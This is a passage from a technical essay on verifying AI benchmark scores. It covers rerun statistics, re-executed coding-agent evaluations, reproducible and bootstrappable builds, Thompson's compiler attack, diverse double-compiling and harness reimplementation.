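A standard calculation gives the number of attempts needed to tell the two rates apart. It requires a choice of error rates. A common choice is a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of noticing the difference when it is real. If all attempts are independent, the number needed on each side is

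n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen error rates. With p₁ = 0.620 and p₂ = 310/480 = 0.6458, the formula gives about 5,460 attempts per side, or eleven runs of a 500-task benchmark. The developer also has to supply eleven runs, but usually publishes only one score. The outsider cannot fully make up for this by running the benchmark more times, because that does not reduce the uncertainty in the developer's single run.

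| Developer's runs | Outsider's runs | Chance of detecting the difference | Odds for the altered build if the averages are exactly 64.6% and 62.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 21% | 2 to 1 |
| 11 | 11 | 80% | 50 to 1 |

These figures are pessimistic, because attempts at the same task are not independent. Some tasks are so easy that the model nearly always solves them, and others are so hard that it nearly always fails. The outsider can use this by comparing the two sides task by task. If *d* is the proportion of tasks on which the two sides reach different verdicts, the number of attempts needed is approximately

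n = 7.85 × d / (p₁ − p₂)².

If the attempts were independent, *d* would be about 0.465, which gives nearly the same answer as before. If the two sides disagree on only 20% of tasks, the number falls to about 2,350 per side, or roughly five runs. If they disagree on 10%, it falls to about 1,200, or between two and three runs.

Pairing by task requires the developer to publish a verdict for every task. In the invented example, that list would contain 480 verdicts and 20 blanks, so anyone could see without statistics that the total was wrong.

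Some benchmarks are too unstable for pairing to help much. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, evaluated one set-up 23 times under identical settings on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks in which agents use external tools and a language model judges their work. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%.

That is about as much variation as chance alone would produce. If the success rate were about two-thirds and every verdict were drawn afresh each time, the scores from 23 evaluations of 95 tasks would typically span 18 to 19 points. Vaghasiya and colleagues attribute the variation to the evaluator, whose judge can change its criteria from one evaluation to the next. If the agent also ran again each time, some of the variation would come from the agent. In either case, a reader could learn almost nothing about a 2.6-point difference from a single rerun of LiveMCPBench,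 and a developer who repeated the run often enough could obtain almost any score in a wide range.

If inference were deterministic, the outsider would need only one run of the public program. That run would score exactly 62.0% if the build, settings, weights, hardware and serving software all matched the developer's and the same tasks timed out. Any other score would show that something differed from the developer's run, but not what. The developer might have used another build, model version or settings. The outsider is rerunning the developer's artifact only if the two artifacts are the same, which is what the outsider wanted to find out.

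### Repeating 11,574 test runs on a second machine

Some variation remains even when no model is involved. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code and uses test results to decide which versions to keep. The archive contains the code changes that each version wrote for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, along with a verdict on each. The researchers reran the tests on the saved code changes, so no model had to produce anything new.

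One study repeated each of 1,929 evaluations six times, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor, for a total of 11,574 runs. The results were stable, with only two evaluations giving mixed verdicts across the three runs with four processors. But in 23 others, all six new runs gave the same verdict, and it differed from the archived one.

Ding and colleagues traced 16 of these 23 to differences in test conditions. Seven followed a change to the list of tests that a solution must pass. Nine involved tests that fetch a web address, which the sealed-off containers could not reach. The remaining seven concerned one task from Django, a framework for building websites. They passed every time although the archive recorded failures, and the reason remained unknown.

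One of the coauthors then repeated all 11,574 runs on a second machine, and the verdicts matched in 11,515 of them (99.49%). Before reading the verdicts, Ding and colleagues had registered a criterion for success that was stricter than a high match rate. It required that the majority verdict change in at most 1% of the evaluations, that the choice of best agent and the ranking of system variants stay the same, and that all 23 disagreements with the archive appear again.

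The majority verdict changed in only 10 of the 1,929 evaluations, and the best agent and the ranking stayed the same. But the seven Django disagreements disappeared, so the study did not meet its own criterion. All 42 runs of those seven evaluations passed on the first machine and failed on the second, with database errors like those in the archive. These runs account for most of the 59 mismatches. A team with only the first machine could have repeated the tests many times without learning that the result depended on the machine.

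The code version, the digests of the code changes and the exit codes matched in every run, so a careful evaluator who checked these records would not have found the problem there either. Ding and colleagues say the matches do not establish that the two environments were identical, and they did not isolate the cause of the problem.

The study also shows why a matching total is weaker evidence than matching verdicts. The archive's best agent had solved 100 of 200 tasks. On the first machine, as many of its verdicts changed from pass to fail as from fail to pass, so the total stayed at 100. Someone who compared only the totals would have concluded that nothing had changed.

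Finally, Ding and colleagues replaced the container images with rebuilt ones from a snapshot of 5 October 2026 and ran the tests again on the second machine. The majority verdict changed in 16 of the 1,929 evaluations, or 0.83%. This comes closer to comparing two builds than the experiments on different harnesses do, although a rebuilt image may also reflect changes to its recipe. Eight of the 16 evaluations were of Astropy, a library for astronomy. They failed in every run with the original images and passed in every run with the rebuilt ones, so repeating them with only one set of images would not have revealed the difference. The two sets contained different versions of pytest, the program that runs the tests, but Ding and colleagues did not establish that this caused the changes.

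## Rebuilding the harness from source and comparing the bytes

A rerun repeats whatever program the developer supplies, so it gives almost no evidence about the source code behind that program. In a rebuild, someone builds the artifact again from the commit the developer named and compares its digest with that of the developer's artifact. In the invented example, the program that leaves timeouts out of the total differs from the code in the public commit. If the developer releases that program, or just its digest, a rebuild of the public commit will reveal the mismatch without any model queries.

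### The definition of a reproducible build

The Reproducible Builds project tries to make this comparison possible for free software. Its *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with "the same source code, build environment and build instructions" can make "bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts". The source code is usually one commit or a source archive. The build environment usually includes dependency versions, build settings, and variables such as the locale, which sets the machine's language and date format. Artifacts include programs, packages and disk images, but usually not build logs.

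The developer decides which parts of the environment matter and which artifacts a claim of reproducibility covers. A developer could therefore truthfully call a harness reproducible after specifying only its Python package, even if the grader runs in a container image that nobody can recreate. Readers should check which artifacts the claim lists.

### How to rebuild an artifact and compare it

The checker first needs the exact source. A full commit identifier is enough to find it, but many projects give only a version tag, a label that someone can move to another commit. In July, Reproducible Builds (2026) reported on VCAligner, a tool that finds a package's commit by comparing file contents. Its developers tested 2,984 packages from PyPI, the main public registry for Python, and found that looking up the version tag, the usual method, failed for 15% of them.

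A build can succeed even when it starts from the wrong commit. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) describes how two rebuilding tools, oss-rebuild and macaron, chose different commits for version 1.5.2 of the Python package freezegun. Oss-rebuild chose the commit with the version tag. Macaron chose the commit named in a signed build record, which was the one that had started the release process. The project had changed its version number in a later commit, so macaron successfully built version 1.5.1.

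Next, the checker needs a record of the build environment. Debian, a large Linux distribution, records this in `.buildinfo` files. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) compares them to a software bill of materials, which is a list of a program's components. Arch Linux, another distribution, puts a similar file inside each package. F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, keeps no systematic record. When Nanni, Malka and colleagues rebuilt old F-Droid apps for *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), they had to infer each app's build system and Java version from its publication date, and were sometimes wrong.

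The checker then recreates the environment on another machine, runs the same build instructions and computes the digest of the result. Software can do this without supervision. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2024) describes a server that checks for new Arch Linux packages every five minutes, rebuilds them and publishes whether each one matched. It ran on a refurbished desktop computer, which had too little memory for the largest packages.

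If the digests differ, the checker can use a program called diffoscope to find out where the two builds differ. It unpacks archives, converts binary files into readable text where it can, and shows the lines that don't match. Nanni and colleagues give two examples. In a Bible app, the copies contained different build times, 2 May 2021 and 30 May 2021, which is a harmless difference. In Joplin, a note-taking app, diffoscope found extra lines of code, probably because the two builds had used different versions of a library. The two copies of Joplin are different programs, and someone would have to work out whether the extra code matters.

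Rebuilding can also reveal honest mistakes. Drexel and colleagues found that 16 Arch Linux packages related to Certbot, a program that obtains security certificates for websites, did not match their rebuilds. The build script used the package's version number to choose a dependency, then updated that number after the dependency was installed. The environment record correctly listed the installed version, but the finished script specified a different one. The same mistake in a harness could give it a different grading library from the one specified in its script.

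### Why honest builds can differ

Two builds of the same source often differ even without tampering. Drexel and colleagues looked at 422 causes of mismatches that Debian's developers had documented by November 2023. Timestamps accounted for 30%, randomness for 17% and file paths for 16%. The common causes all have standard remedies.

| Cause | How it changes the artifact | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A build tool writes the current time into a file | Remove the time, or set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, a variable that gives build tools a fixed date to use |
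| Paths | A compiler writes the full path of the build directory into the program | Make the compiler write relative paths, or build in the same directory |
| File order | An archive contains files in the order in which the disk happened to list them | Sort the files by name first |
| Locale and time zone | Language and time settings change sorting, dates or text encoding | Use one fixed locale and time zone |
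| Compiler version | Another version produces different instructions from the same source | Record the version and install the same one |
| Randomness | A tool generates random identifiers or writes items in random order | Fix the seed, or sort the items |

The fix can be very small. A Python script in fwupd, which updates the firmware of Linux devices, compressed a file and wrote the current time into its header. Drexel and colleagues sent the developers a patch that removes the time, which should fix the problem in every distribution that packages the new release. The Reproducible Builds project maintains disorderfs, a file system that can deliberately list files in a different order so that testing can expose dependence on file order.

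Pinning a build environment fixes what goes into a build, for example with a lock file and an exact compiler version, but it does not guarantee identical output. If the build writes the current time into a file, two builds in the same pinned environment will differ. Conversely, a build that ignores the clock and sorts its files may give identical bytes on machines with different time zones and languages. A lock file lets other people start from the same dependencies, but it does not prove that the harness is reproducible.

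Container images are especially hard to reproduce. In February, Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised a study by Oreofe Solarin of 2,000 code repositories that contained instructions for building an image with Docker. Only 56% of the repositories produced an image. Of those, 2.7% gave identical bytes when built twice without special configuration. Solarin raised the figure to about 21% by changing the configuration of the build infrastructure.

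### What a match and a mismatch prove

Dietrich and White write the principle behind reproducible builds as

src₁ = src₂ ⇒ build₁(src₁) = build₂(src₂).

Here src₁ and build₁ are the developer's source and build process, and src₂ and build₂ are the checker's. If the sources are equal, the artifacts have equal bytes, as long as the two build processes agree on everything else that affects the result, such as dependency versions.

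If a harness's build always produces the same bytes from the same source, a mismatch proves that the developer's artifact came from a different source. A build that writes the current time into a file doesn't meet this condition, so its bytes may differ even when the source is the same.

A match is useful even if the developer started from a slightly different version of the source, for instance one with an extra comment that the compiler discards. The checker has produced the same bytes from the named source, so the resulting program is the same. A match can still mislead, mainly if a compromised compiler adds the same malicious code to both builds.

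A rerun of the same artifact had a likelihood ratio of 1, whereas a matching rebuild is extremely strong evidence that the artifact corresponds to the public commit, because an altered program would practically never have the same digest as a build of that commit. If honest builds match with probability *r*, a mismatch favours an altered build by a ratio of 1/(1 − *r*), which is 50 to 1 at *r* = 98% but only about 1.2 to 1 at *r* = 19%.

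### Accepting equivalence instead of identity

Dietrich and White also give a weaker principle for software whose builds rarely match exactly:

src₁ = src₂ ⇒ build₁(src₁) ≃ build₂(src₂).

The sign ≃ means that the two artifacts are equivalent. Dietrich and White require that this relation be reflexive, symmetric and transitive, as equality is, and that identical artifacts always count as equivalent. Equivalent artifacts must also behave the same way, and a tool that classifies two artifacts as equivalent must record the basis for that result so a person can check it.

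One way to define such a relation is to convert each artifact into a standard form and compare the results:

P ≃ Q ⇔ norm(P) = norm(Q).

Dietrich and White built a tool called daleq4py that converts wheels, the usual package files for Python, to a standard form for comparison. If two people build the same package with different versions of setuptools, a standard Python build tool, their wheels will differ in the metadata file that names the build tool and its version. The list of file digests in each wheel will then differ too. daleq4py leaves out the build tool's name if the tool is on a list of trusted ones. It also leaves out the list of digests, because it computes the digests itself. Other rules remove comments and formatting from Python code and ignore some changes in where a wheel stores its licence files.

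The weaker principle does not guarantee that the two artifacts are the same program. The checker has to trust that daleq4py's rules ignore only differences that don't affect behaviour. Dietrich and White reviewed the rules carefully by hand but have no machine-checked proof. Their tool records which rules it applied to which data, although the record omits some of the conditions the rules tested.

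For many kinds of text file, daleq4py ignores the difference between Windows and Linux line endings. This is safe for most software, because Python usually converts line endings when it reads text, but it could be unsafe for a harness. If a harness reads its prompts or reference answers as raw bytes, different line endings change what the model receives or what the grader compares. A grader that requires an exact match, like the one for FLARE's HEADLINES task, could then reject a correct answer.

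Two equivalent wheels can have different digests, so a checker cannot test for equivalence with only the digest of the developer's wheel and needs the developer to supply the wheel itself.

### An attempt to rebuild 10,449 Python releases

Harnesses are mostly Python, so Dietrich and White's test of popular PyPI packages is a good guide to how often these checks might work. They took up to five recent releases of each of about 2,450 packages, 12,180 releases in all, and removed 1,731 with compiled components because neither macaron nor oss-rebuild builds those. For each of the remaining 10,449, they used both tools to try to find the source, work out the build instructions and produce a new wheel.

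| Result | macaron | oss-rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt | 7,106 (68.0% of releases) | 5,908 (56.5% of releases) |
| Byte-identical to the wheel on PyPI | 1,092 (15.4% of rebuilds) | 1,131 (19.1% of rebuilds) |
| Python files match the chosen source | 5,960 (83.9% of rebuilds) | 5,541 (93.8% of rebuilds) |
| Shown equivalent to the wheel on PyPI | 3,588 (60.2% of source matches) | 4,374 (78.9% of source matches) |

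The equivalence percentages look high partly because they exclude the releases that failed earlier. Of all 10,449 releases, macaron produced equivalent wheels for 34% and oss-rebuild for 42%. Only about 11% gave identical bytes with either tool.

If only 19% of honest builds match, a mismatch is very weak evidence of tampering. Dietrich and White warn that engineers who have to examine thousands of harmless mismatches will start to ignore the alerts, including any real ones. A wheel also isn't suspicious just because daleq4py could not show that it was equivalent, since the tool's rules do not cover every harmless difference.

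Many rebuilds failed because information was missing. Macaron could not find the right repository or commit in 42% of its failures, and the same was true of 25% of oss-rebuild's failures. The tools themselves caused some failures. For example, oss-rebuild failed on 343 releases because it looked for a metadata folder under a slightly different spelling of the package's name, such as "Pygments" for "pygments".

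A harness developer can do much better than these averages by publishing the exact commit, build command and environment, so that nobody has to guess them. The choice of build tool also matters. Dietrich and White cite an earlier study by Benedetti and colleagues, which found that timestamps in the package archive were the main cause of mismatches on PyPI. Most of the packages that matched were built with a tool that sets such metadata to fixed values.

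Pure-Python packages also allow a simpler check. A wheel contains the package's Python source files, so anyone can unpack it and compare them with the files at the named commit. Dietrich and White did this, ignoring comments and formatting, and the files matched for 93.8% of oss-rebuild's rebuilds. In the invented example, this comparison would reveal the altered timeout rule if the rule is in a Python file, but it would miss a change to a settings file. It could also raise false alarms, because some builds generate or rewrite Python files.

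### Results for Android apps and Linux packages

Other kinds of software have much higher rates of matching builds. Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of F-Droid apps, dating back to 2018, that had matched in an earlier test. They rebuilt 15,831 (83.7%), and 94% of those still gave identical bytes. Because every version had matched before, these figures measure how well reproducibility lasts, not how common it is.

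Older apps were harder to rebuild. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures, and in another 10% the source code was no longer available. Only around half of the apps about five years old could still be tested. Developers who want a score to remain checkable should therefore archive the harness's dependencies along with its source. Better tools can also help, as Nanni and colleagues note that Nix, a package manager designed to preserve build environments, had a rebuild rate above 99% even for packages several years old.

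When Drexel and colleagues compared Arch Linux and Debian in November 2023, 75.8% of Arch Linux's packages were reproducible, compared with 95.2% of Debian's. No major distribution then required its packages to be reproducible, but Debian changed this in May 2026. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian now blocks new packages from its testing version if nobody can reproduce them, and blocks updates that make an existing package less reproducible. Gevers said in a follow-up message that developers can request exceptions.

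Debian packages go through two tests. The first builds each package under deliberately varied conditions. Reproducible Builds reports that, for Debian's next release on ordinary 64-bit PCs, 95.4% of packages passed this stress test, 3.3% gave different bytes and 0.9% failed to build. The second test uses the `.buildinfo` files to recreate the packages that Debian distributes. Over 98% of packages passed it on every type of processor, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. Gevers writes that the second test matters more to users, even though some people call it the easy one. It is also closer to what checking a harness requires, since the checker only has to match one particular artifact, not show that every machine would produce it.

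Debian builds its packages on its own machines and can set rules for all of them, while PyPI distributes wheels that thousands of projects have built in their own ways. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate a Debian package but is routine for a typical Python package.

### A harness with forty dependencies and two container images

A harness might consist of its own Python package, forty Python dependencies and two container images, one for the agent and one for the grader. In Dietrich and White's original sample, 14% of releases had compiled components. At that rate, about six of the forty dependencies would contain compiled code and 34 would be pure Python. If the other rates in their study and Solarin's also apply, a checker who tries to rebuild everything could expect roughly the following results.

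| Part | Number | Likely result today |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's own package | 1 | Identical, if the developer has removed the usual causes of mismatch |
| Pure-Python dependencies | 34 | About 4 identical, and 12 to 14 shown equivalent (probably including those 4) |
| Dependencies with compiled code | 6 | Neither macaron nor oss-rebuild would attempt them |
| Container images | 2 | Probably neither identical |

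A single digest for the whole harness, such as the digest of an archive containing all 43 parts, would almost certainly fail to match after a rebuild, because every part would have to match. If each of the 34 pure-Python dependencies had an independent 19% chance of matching, the chance of all of them matching would be 0.19³⁴, or less than one in 10²⁴. Packages that share a build tool tend to match or fail together, which makes the odds less extreme, but the compiled packages and images would still have to match as well. Even at Debian's rate of 98%, all 43 parts would match only 42% of the time if they were independent.

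A single combined digest would also hide how close the match was. If 42 parts match and the grader's image differs only in a date, the combined digest fails to match, just as it would if the developer had rewritten the grader. Separate digests let the checker confirm the parts that match and use diffoscope on the others.

The checker doesn't have to rebuild all forty dependencies. The Reproducible Builds definition treats them as part of the build environment, so the checker can download the files the developer used and check their digests against the lock file. The harness's own package can then match even if nobody can rebuild any of the dependencies. A match supports the narrower claim that the harness came from the named commit and ran with these published packages. It gives no evidence that those packages came from their public source code.

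The checker can also download the container images if the developer publishes them. The checker can then extract the harness's files from each image, compare them with the rebuilt package, and inspect the remaining files separately. Grading with rebuilt images would be risky even if they came from the same recipe, since rebuilt images changed the verdicts on several Astropy tasks.

### Whether the matching artifact was the one that ran

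A matching rebuild shows that the developer's artifact corresponds to the public commit, but not that the developer used that artifact to produce the score. If the invented developer published a clean image, every rebuild might match it byte for byte even though a different image had produced the 64.6%.

Rebuilding the harness again would not show which build produced the reported result, because the comparison uses files that could all have existed before the evaluation began. That evidence has to come from the run itself, such as a trustworthy record of the digest of the program that started.

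## What makes a check independent

A byte-for-byte match between two builds can mislead if both builders used the same compromised compiler. The same fault affects both builds, so the second adds no evidence about it. Someone other than the developer can unknowingly share the developer's tools, files and assumptions, even though people usually call a check by such a person independent.

### A definition, and six things that checks can share

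Two checks of a claim are independent if no shared cause could make both give the same wrong answer. If two independent checks are wrong with probabilities *a* and *b*, both are wrong with probability *a* × *b*. A shared cause raises that probability. Independence depends on the type of fault. For example, two people using the same compiler can catch each other's typing errors but not an error in the compiler.

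Checks of a harness can share six things:

- People and interests. People tend to repeat their own mistakes, and a colleague who benefits from a high score has less reason to look for faults.
- The machine, including its processor, operating system and network access.
- Build tools, such as the compiler, the Python interpreter and the program that packs the files.
- Dependency mirrors, which are servers that hold copies of published packages. If someone replaces a file on a mirror, everyone who downloads it gets the same replacement. A lock file with digests prevents this only if its author had the right file to begin with.
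- The source code. A bug in the grader gives the same wrong verdicts however many people build it.
- The expected answer. Someone who knows that the score should be 64.6% may adjust the settings until that number appears and then stop.

The four most common kinds of check differ in how much they share with the original work.

| | Rerun by the developer | Rerun by a coauthor | Rebuild by a stranger | Reimplementation by a stranger |
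|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and interests | Shared | Different person, same interests | Separate | Separate |
| Machine | Usually shared | Often separate | Separate | Separate |
| Build tools | Shared | Shared | Mostly shared | Partly shared |
| Dependency mirrors | Shared | Shared | Mostly shared | Often shared |
| Source code | Shared | Shared | Shared | Separate, except for the tasks and any borrowed code |
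| Expected answer | Known | Known | Known | Known |

A coauthor's rerun can find a fault even if it differs from the developer's run only in the person and the machine. When one of Ding's coauthors repeated the team's test runs on a second machine, seven evaluations that had always passed began to fail.

When a stranger rebuilds the artifact, using the developer's source code doesn't weaken the check, because the claim being tested is that the artifact came from that source. Knowing the expected digest also does little harm, since nobody can reach it by adjusting settings, although a lazy rebuilder could copy it without building anything. Sharing the developer's build tools does weaken the check, but this is hard to avoid. A different compiler usually produces different bytes, so an exact match requires the developer's versions.

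### Thompson's argument about compilers

The classic argument about shared build tools is Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), which explains how a compiler can give a program behaviour that appears in no source code.

Many compilers are written in the language they compile. The C compiler that Thompson used was written in C, so making a new version required a working binary of an old one. Information can pass from the old binary to the new one without appearing in the source. Thompson's harmless example is `\v`, the notation for the vertical tab character. A programmer who adds this notation to the compiler must first write the character's code, 11, in the compiler's source. Once a binary with that number exists, the programmer can replace the 11 with `\v`, because the existing binary will supply the number. Every later binary will contain the 11, though the source no longer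 does.

A malicious change can survive in the same way. Thompson altered the compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, the program also accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change that took effect when the compiler compiled its own source and put both changes into the new binary. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. Compiling the clean source with the altered binary would still produce an altered compiler.

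Reading source code can establish what a program does only if the tools that built it are sound. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that he could have used an assembler, a loader or processor microcode instead of a compiler, and that changes at these lower levels would be harder to find.

Writing a harness in Python does not protect it from a compromised compiler. As David A. Wheeler notes in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), an interpreted program needs an interpreter, which is ultimately machine code, so an attacker can target the interpreter instead. An altered compiler could in principle produce a Python interpreter that changes how one particular grader counts timeouts. Many unrelated people using that interpreter could then rebuild the harness and get the right digest,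 yet still count timeouts differently from the harness's published rule.

Thompson tried his attack on another group at Bell Labs. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* relays Thompson's later account that a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying broke, though Thompson was not sure they ever understood what had happened. Criminals have also attacked build tools. In 2015, they persuaded app developers to use a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's development software, and the security company FireEye estimated that this put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps.

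Anyone who wanted to raise a benchmark score dishonestly would be unlikely to tamper with a shared build tool, because they could simply run a different container image. An ordinary bug in a shared tool is more likely, and it can also make every rebuild produce the same faulty program.

### Diverse double-compiling

Diverse double-compiling is a way to test a compiler for hidden changes like Thompson's. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out in detail. Suppose a checker wants to test a compiler, A. Its developers say that they compiled A's source with an older compiler, P, whose source is also available. The checker needs a third compiler, T, from a different origin, and takes four steps:

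1. Repeat the developers' own process by compiling A's source with P's binary. If the result does not match A, something in the process is uncontrolled, and a mismatch later on would mean little. Wheeler found that this step often fails because organisations have not recorded everything it requires.
2. Compile P's source with T. The result, P′, has different bytes from P because a different compiler made it, but it should behave in the same way.
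3. Compile A's source with P′ to get A′.
4. Compare A′ with A byte for byte.

If c(s, x) means the result of compiling source s with compiler x, and s_A and s_P are the sources of A and P, then

A′ = c(s_A, c(s_P, T)).

A′ should match A exactly, even though different compilers normally produce different bytes. Wheeler explains this with a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into two different files, but both files will print 4. In the same way, P and P′ are different files that should give the same output for the same input. Here the outputs are the compilers A and A′, so they should be identical.

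If P contained Thompson's changes, P would have put them into A. T would not put them into P′, so A′ would lack them and would not match A.

The method rests on three main assumptions. First, nothing in T, the machines, the comparison program or the way the checker obtained the files may affect this particular test, though T can be slow, faulty or even malicious in other respects. Second, T must correctly handle the language of P's source, including any non-standard features it uses. Third, P's source must describe a deterministic compiler, although T itself need not be deterministic. Wheeler formally proves that, under a full list of such assumptions, a match means that A's binary corresponds to its source. He also tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate malicious change, which the test detected.

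Diverse double-compiling removes the need to trust the line of binaries that compiler A descends from. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both A and a second compiler, T, in ways that give the same result, and the checker can choose T after the attack or write it privately. Switching to T for all everyday work would not give the same protection, because everyone would then depend on T alone.

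The checker still has to trust T and the hardware for this one test. Someone also has to read the source, because a match shows only that the binary corresponds to it. Wheeler mentions a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that added calls for collecting usage data to the programs it compiled, and says his method would not typically detect this sort of behaviour.

The choice of T matters a great deal. Developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler, recreated its binary exactly on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomes the result but says it adds only limited confidence, because all three tests used GCC and the distributions shared many other components. The developers later got the same bytes with a different compiler, tcc, though Wheeler says the details are sketchy.

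### Bootstrappable builds

Another approach is to avoid starting from a large compiler binary. A build is bootstrappable if there is a clear path from very little binary code, or ideally none, to a working set of build tools. Drexel and colleagues give the Java Development Kit as an example of a circular dependency, because building it from source requires an existing copy. A bootstrapping project breaks such loops with intermediate compilers written in other languages.

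A modern compiler can be built from source by starting with a tiny program and using each tool to build a slightly more capable one. Lamb and Zacchiroli reported in *Reproducible Builds* (2021) that a 6 KB binary was enough to start a chain that leads through TCC, a small compiler, to GCC, which can build almost all other tools.

This removes the need to trust a ready-made compiler, which is far too large for a person to check by hand. A verifier must still trust or check the 6 KB binary, the hardware, any operating system that the early steps run on, and the source code for every step.

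A stranger who wants to rebuild a harness can also bootstrap the developer's version of the compiler instead of downloading the same binary. The two harness builds then no longer share that binary as a possible source of error, and the compiler should still produce the same bytes.

### Agreement among several rebuilders

A reader who cannot rebuild a harness can rely on others to do it. Several builders each build the artifact from the named commit and publish its digest, and the reader compares these digests with the digest of the developer's copy. This works only if every build of the commit produces an identical artifact, which is not yet true of most Python packages.

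Lamb and Zacchiroli describe two versions of the scheme. In one, the reader relies on a small set of trusted builders. In the other, many partly trusted builders announce their digests, and if they disagree, the reader may trust the digest that at least 50% of them report. An attacker would then need to take over at least half the builders. With an even number of builders, two digests could each reach exactly 50%. A working rule would therefore need a strict majority and some way to stop one person from posing as many builders.

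The protection depends heavily on what the builders share. Suppose that an attacker controls each of three builders with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The attacker controls all three with probability

0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

Now suppose that all three downloaded their compiler from the same mirror, and that the file there is corrupt with probability 0.01. All three builds are bad if the compiler is corrupt, or if it is sound and the attacker controls every builder:

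0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101.

This is about 81 times the earlier figure, even though the corrupt compiler is only a fifth as likely as the takeover of any single builder.

Adding more builders of the same kind does almost nothing. With ten of them, the chance of ten separate takeovers is about 1 in 10 trillion, but the total risk is still 0.01 because of the compiler. It helps far more to change one of the original three. If one builder bootstraps its own compiler, the corrupt file affects only the other two, and the chance that all three are bad falls to

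(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05²) × 0.05 ≈ 0.0006.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for harness builders. The figure for separate takeovers is probably too high, because three unconnected attackers would also have to produce identical altered files, whereas a corrupt compiler does that automatically.

The majority rule is riskier than requiring every builder to agree, because two bad builders out of three are enough to mislead the reader.

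| Rule | Chance of accepting a bad build, separate takeovers only | Chance with the shared compiler |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 0.000125 | 0.0101 |
| Two of three are enough | 0.00725 | 0.0172 |

In return, one bad builder cannot block a decision. If all three had to agree, an attacker would have a 14% chance of controlling at least one through separate takeovers alone, and could then prevent agreement. That delay matters to someone who has to install a security update today. A person checking a benchmark score can usually wait, so it makes more sense to require full agreement and investigate any digest that differs.

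Few independent groups of builders exist. Drexel and colleagues found only a few testing platforms in November 2023, most of them run by the Reproducible Builds project, so separate platforms were often run by the same people. Lamb and Zacchiroli wrote that there was still no practical way to agree on the right digest. Reproducible Builds' *Sharing certifications* mentions a plan for several Debian developers to sign statements that they had reproduced a build, and calls for more research.

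### Writing the harness again

Every rebuild uses the harness's source code, so if the grader has a bug, even a perfect rebuild will have the same bug. A reimplementation is new code written from the benchmark's description, so it may not.

New code is not fully independent. Wheeler's dissertation describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson where different programmers wrote programs to the same specification. When one program failed on some input, the others were more likely than chance to fail on it too. Wheeler suggests that an unusually complex part of a specification could cause this. He argues that the finding does not undermine diverse double-compiling, which looks for deliberate changes and uses only one pair of inputs. The finding does apply to harnesses, because two people can easily misread the same vague sentence in a benchmark's description.

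In *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) built language models that can fill in missing words in any order, and used their own reimplemented harness to compare them with four models from other teams. They checked the harness by comparing its scores for those four models with the scores the other teams had published. The median difference over 18 comparisons was about two points, but two coding scores differed by more than 13. The table gives five of the 18 comparisons.

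| Model and benchmark | Published score | Score from the new harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B on MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.9 | 65.88 | 0.0 |
| LLaDA-8B on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.3 | 71.34 | +1.0 |
| CoDA on MBPP+ (short programs, harder tests) | 46.0 | 41.01 | −5.0 |
| Dream-7B on HumanEval (short programs) | 57.9 | 44.51 | −13.4 |
| Dream-Coder-7B on MBPP (short programs) | 75.9 | 62.40 | −13.5 |

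The close matches support the published findings, and they are more convincing because the teams had different interests. The other teams had reason to want high scores for their models, while Xue and colleagues were comparing those models with their own. But the matches do not show which program produced any published score, since two different programs can easily agree to within two points.

The large gaps do not show that the published scores were wrong. Dream-Coder's developers used 378 MBPP problems, while Xue and colleagues used 500, so the two scores measure different things. For Dream-7B on HumanEval, the developers sampled answers at random and cleaned them up with a separate program, whereas the new harness always chose the highest-confidence word. Xue and colleagues plausibly attribute both gaps to such choices, but the comparison alone cannot rule out a mistake in either harness.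 Changing the prompt format, another possible cause, raised Dream-Coder's MBPP score by only 1.4 points.

The new harness also took its answer checker for MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from lm-evaluation-harness. Any bug in that checker would affect every harness that uses it. This does not weaken the 18 comparisons, because MATH500 was not among them, but it shows how a reimplementation can share a grader with the work it checks.

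In the invented example, a rebuild would reveal the altered timeout rule, but a reimplementation would probably miss it. The rule changed the score by only 2.6 points, and six of the 18 gaps that Xue and colleagues found were larger than that.

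## Signed and hardware-attested records of how a build was made

Most Python packages and container images do not rebuild to identical bytes, so many harness developers cannot yet publish a digest that others could reproduce. The machine that makes the build can instead write and sign a record of what it did. A reader can check the record in seconds without rebuilding anything, but has to trust whoever signed it.

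### What a signature proves

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key private and uses it to compute a signature from a document's bytes. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed those bytes, and the check fails if one character of the document has changed.

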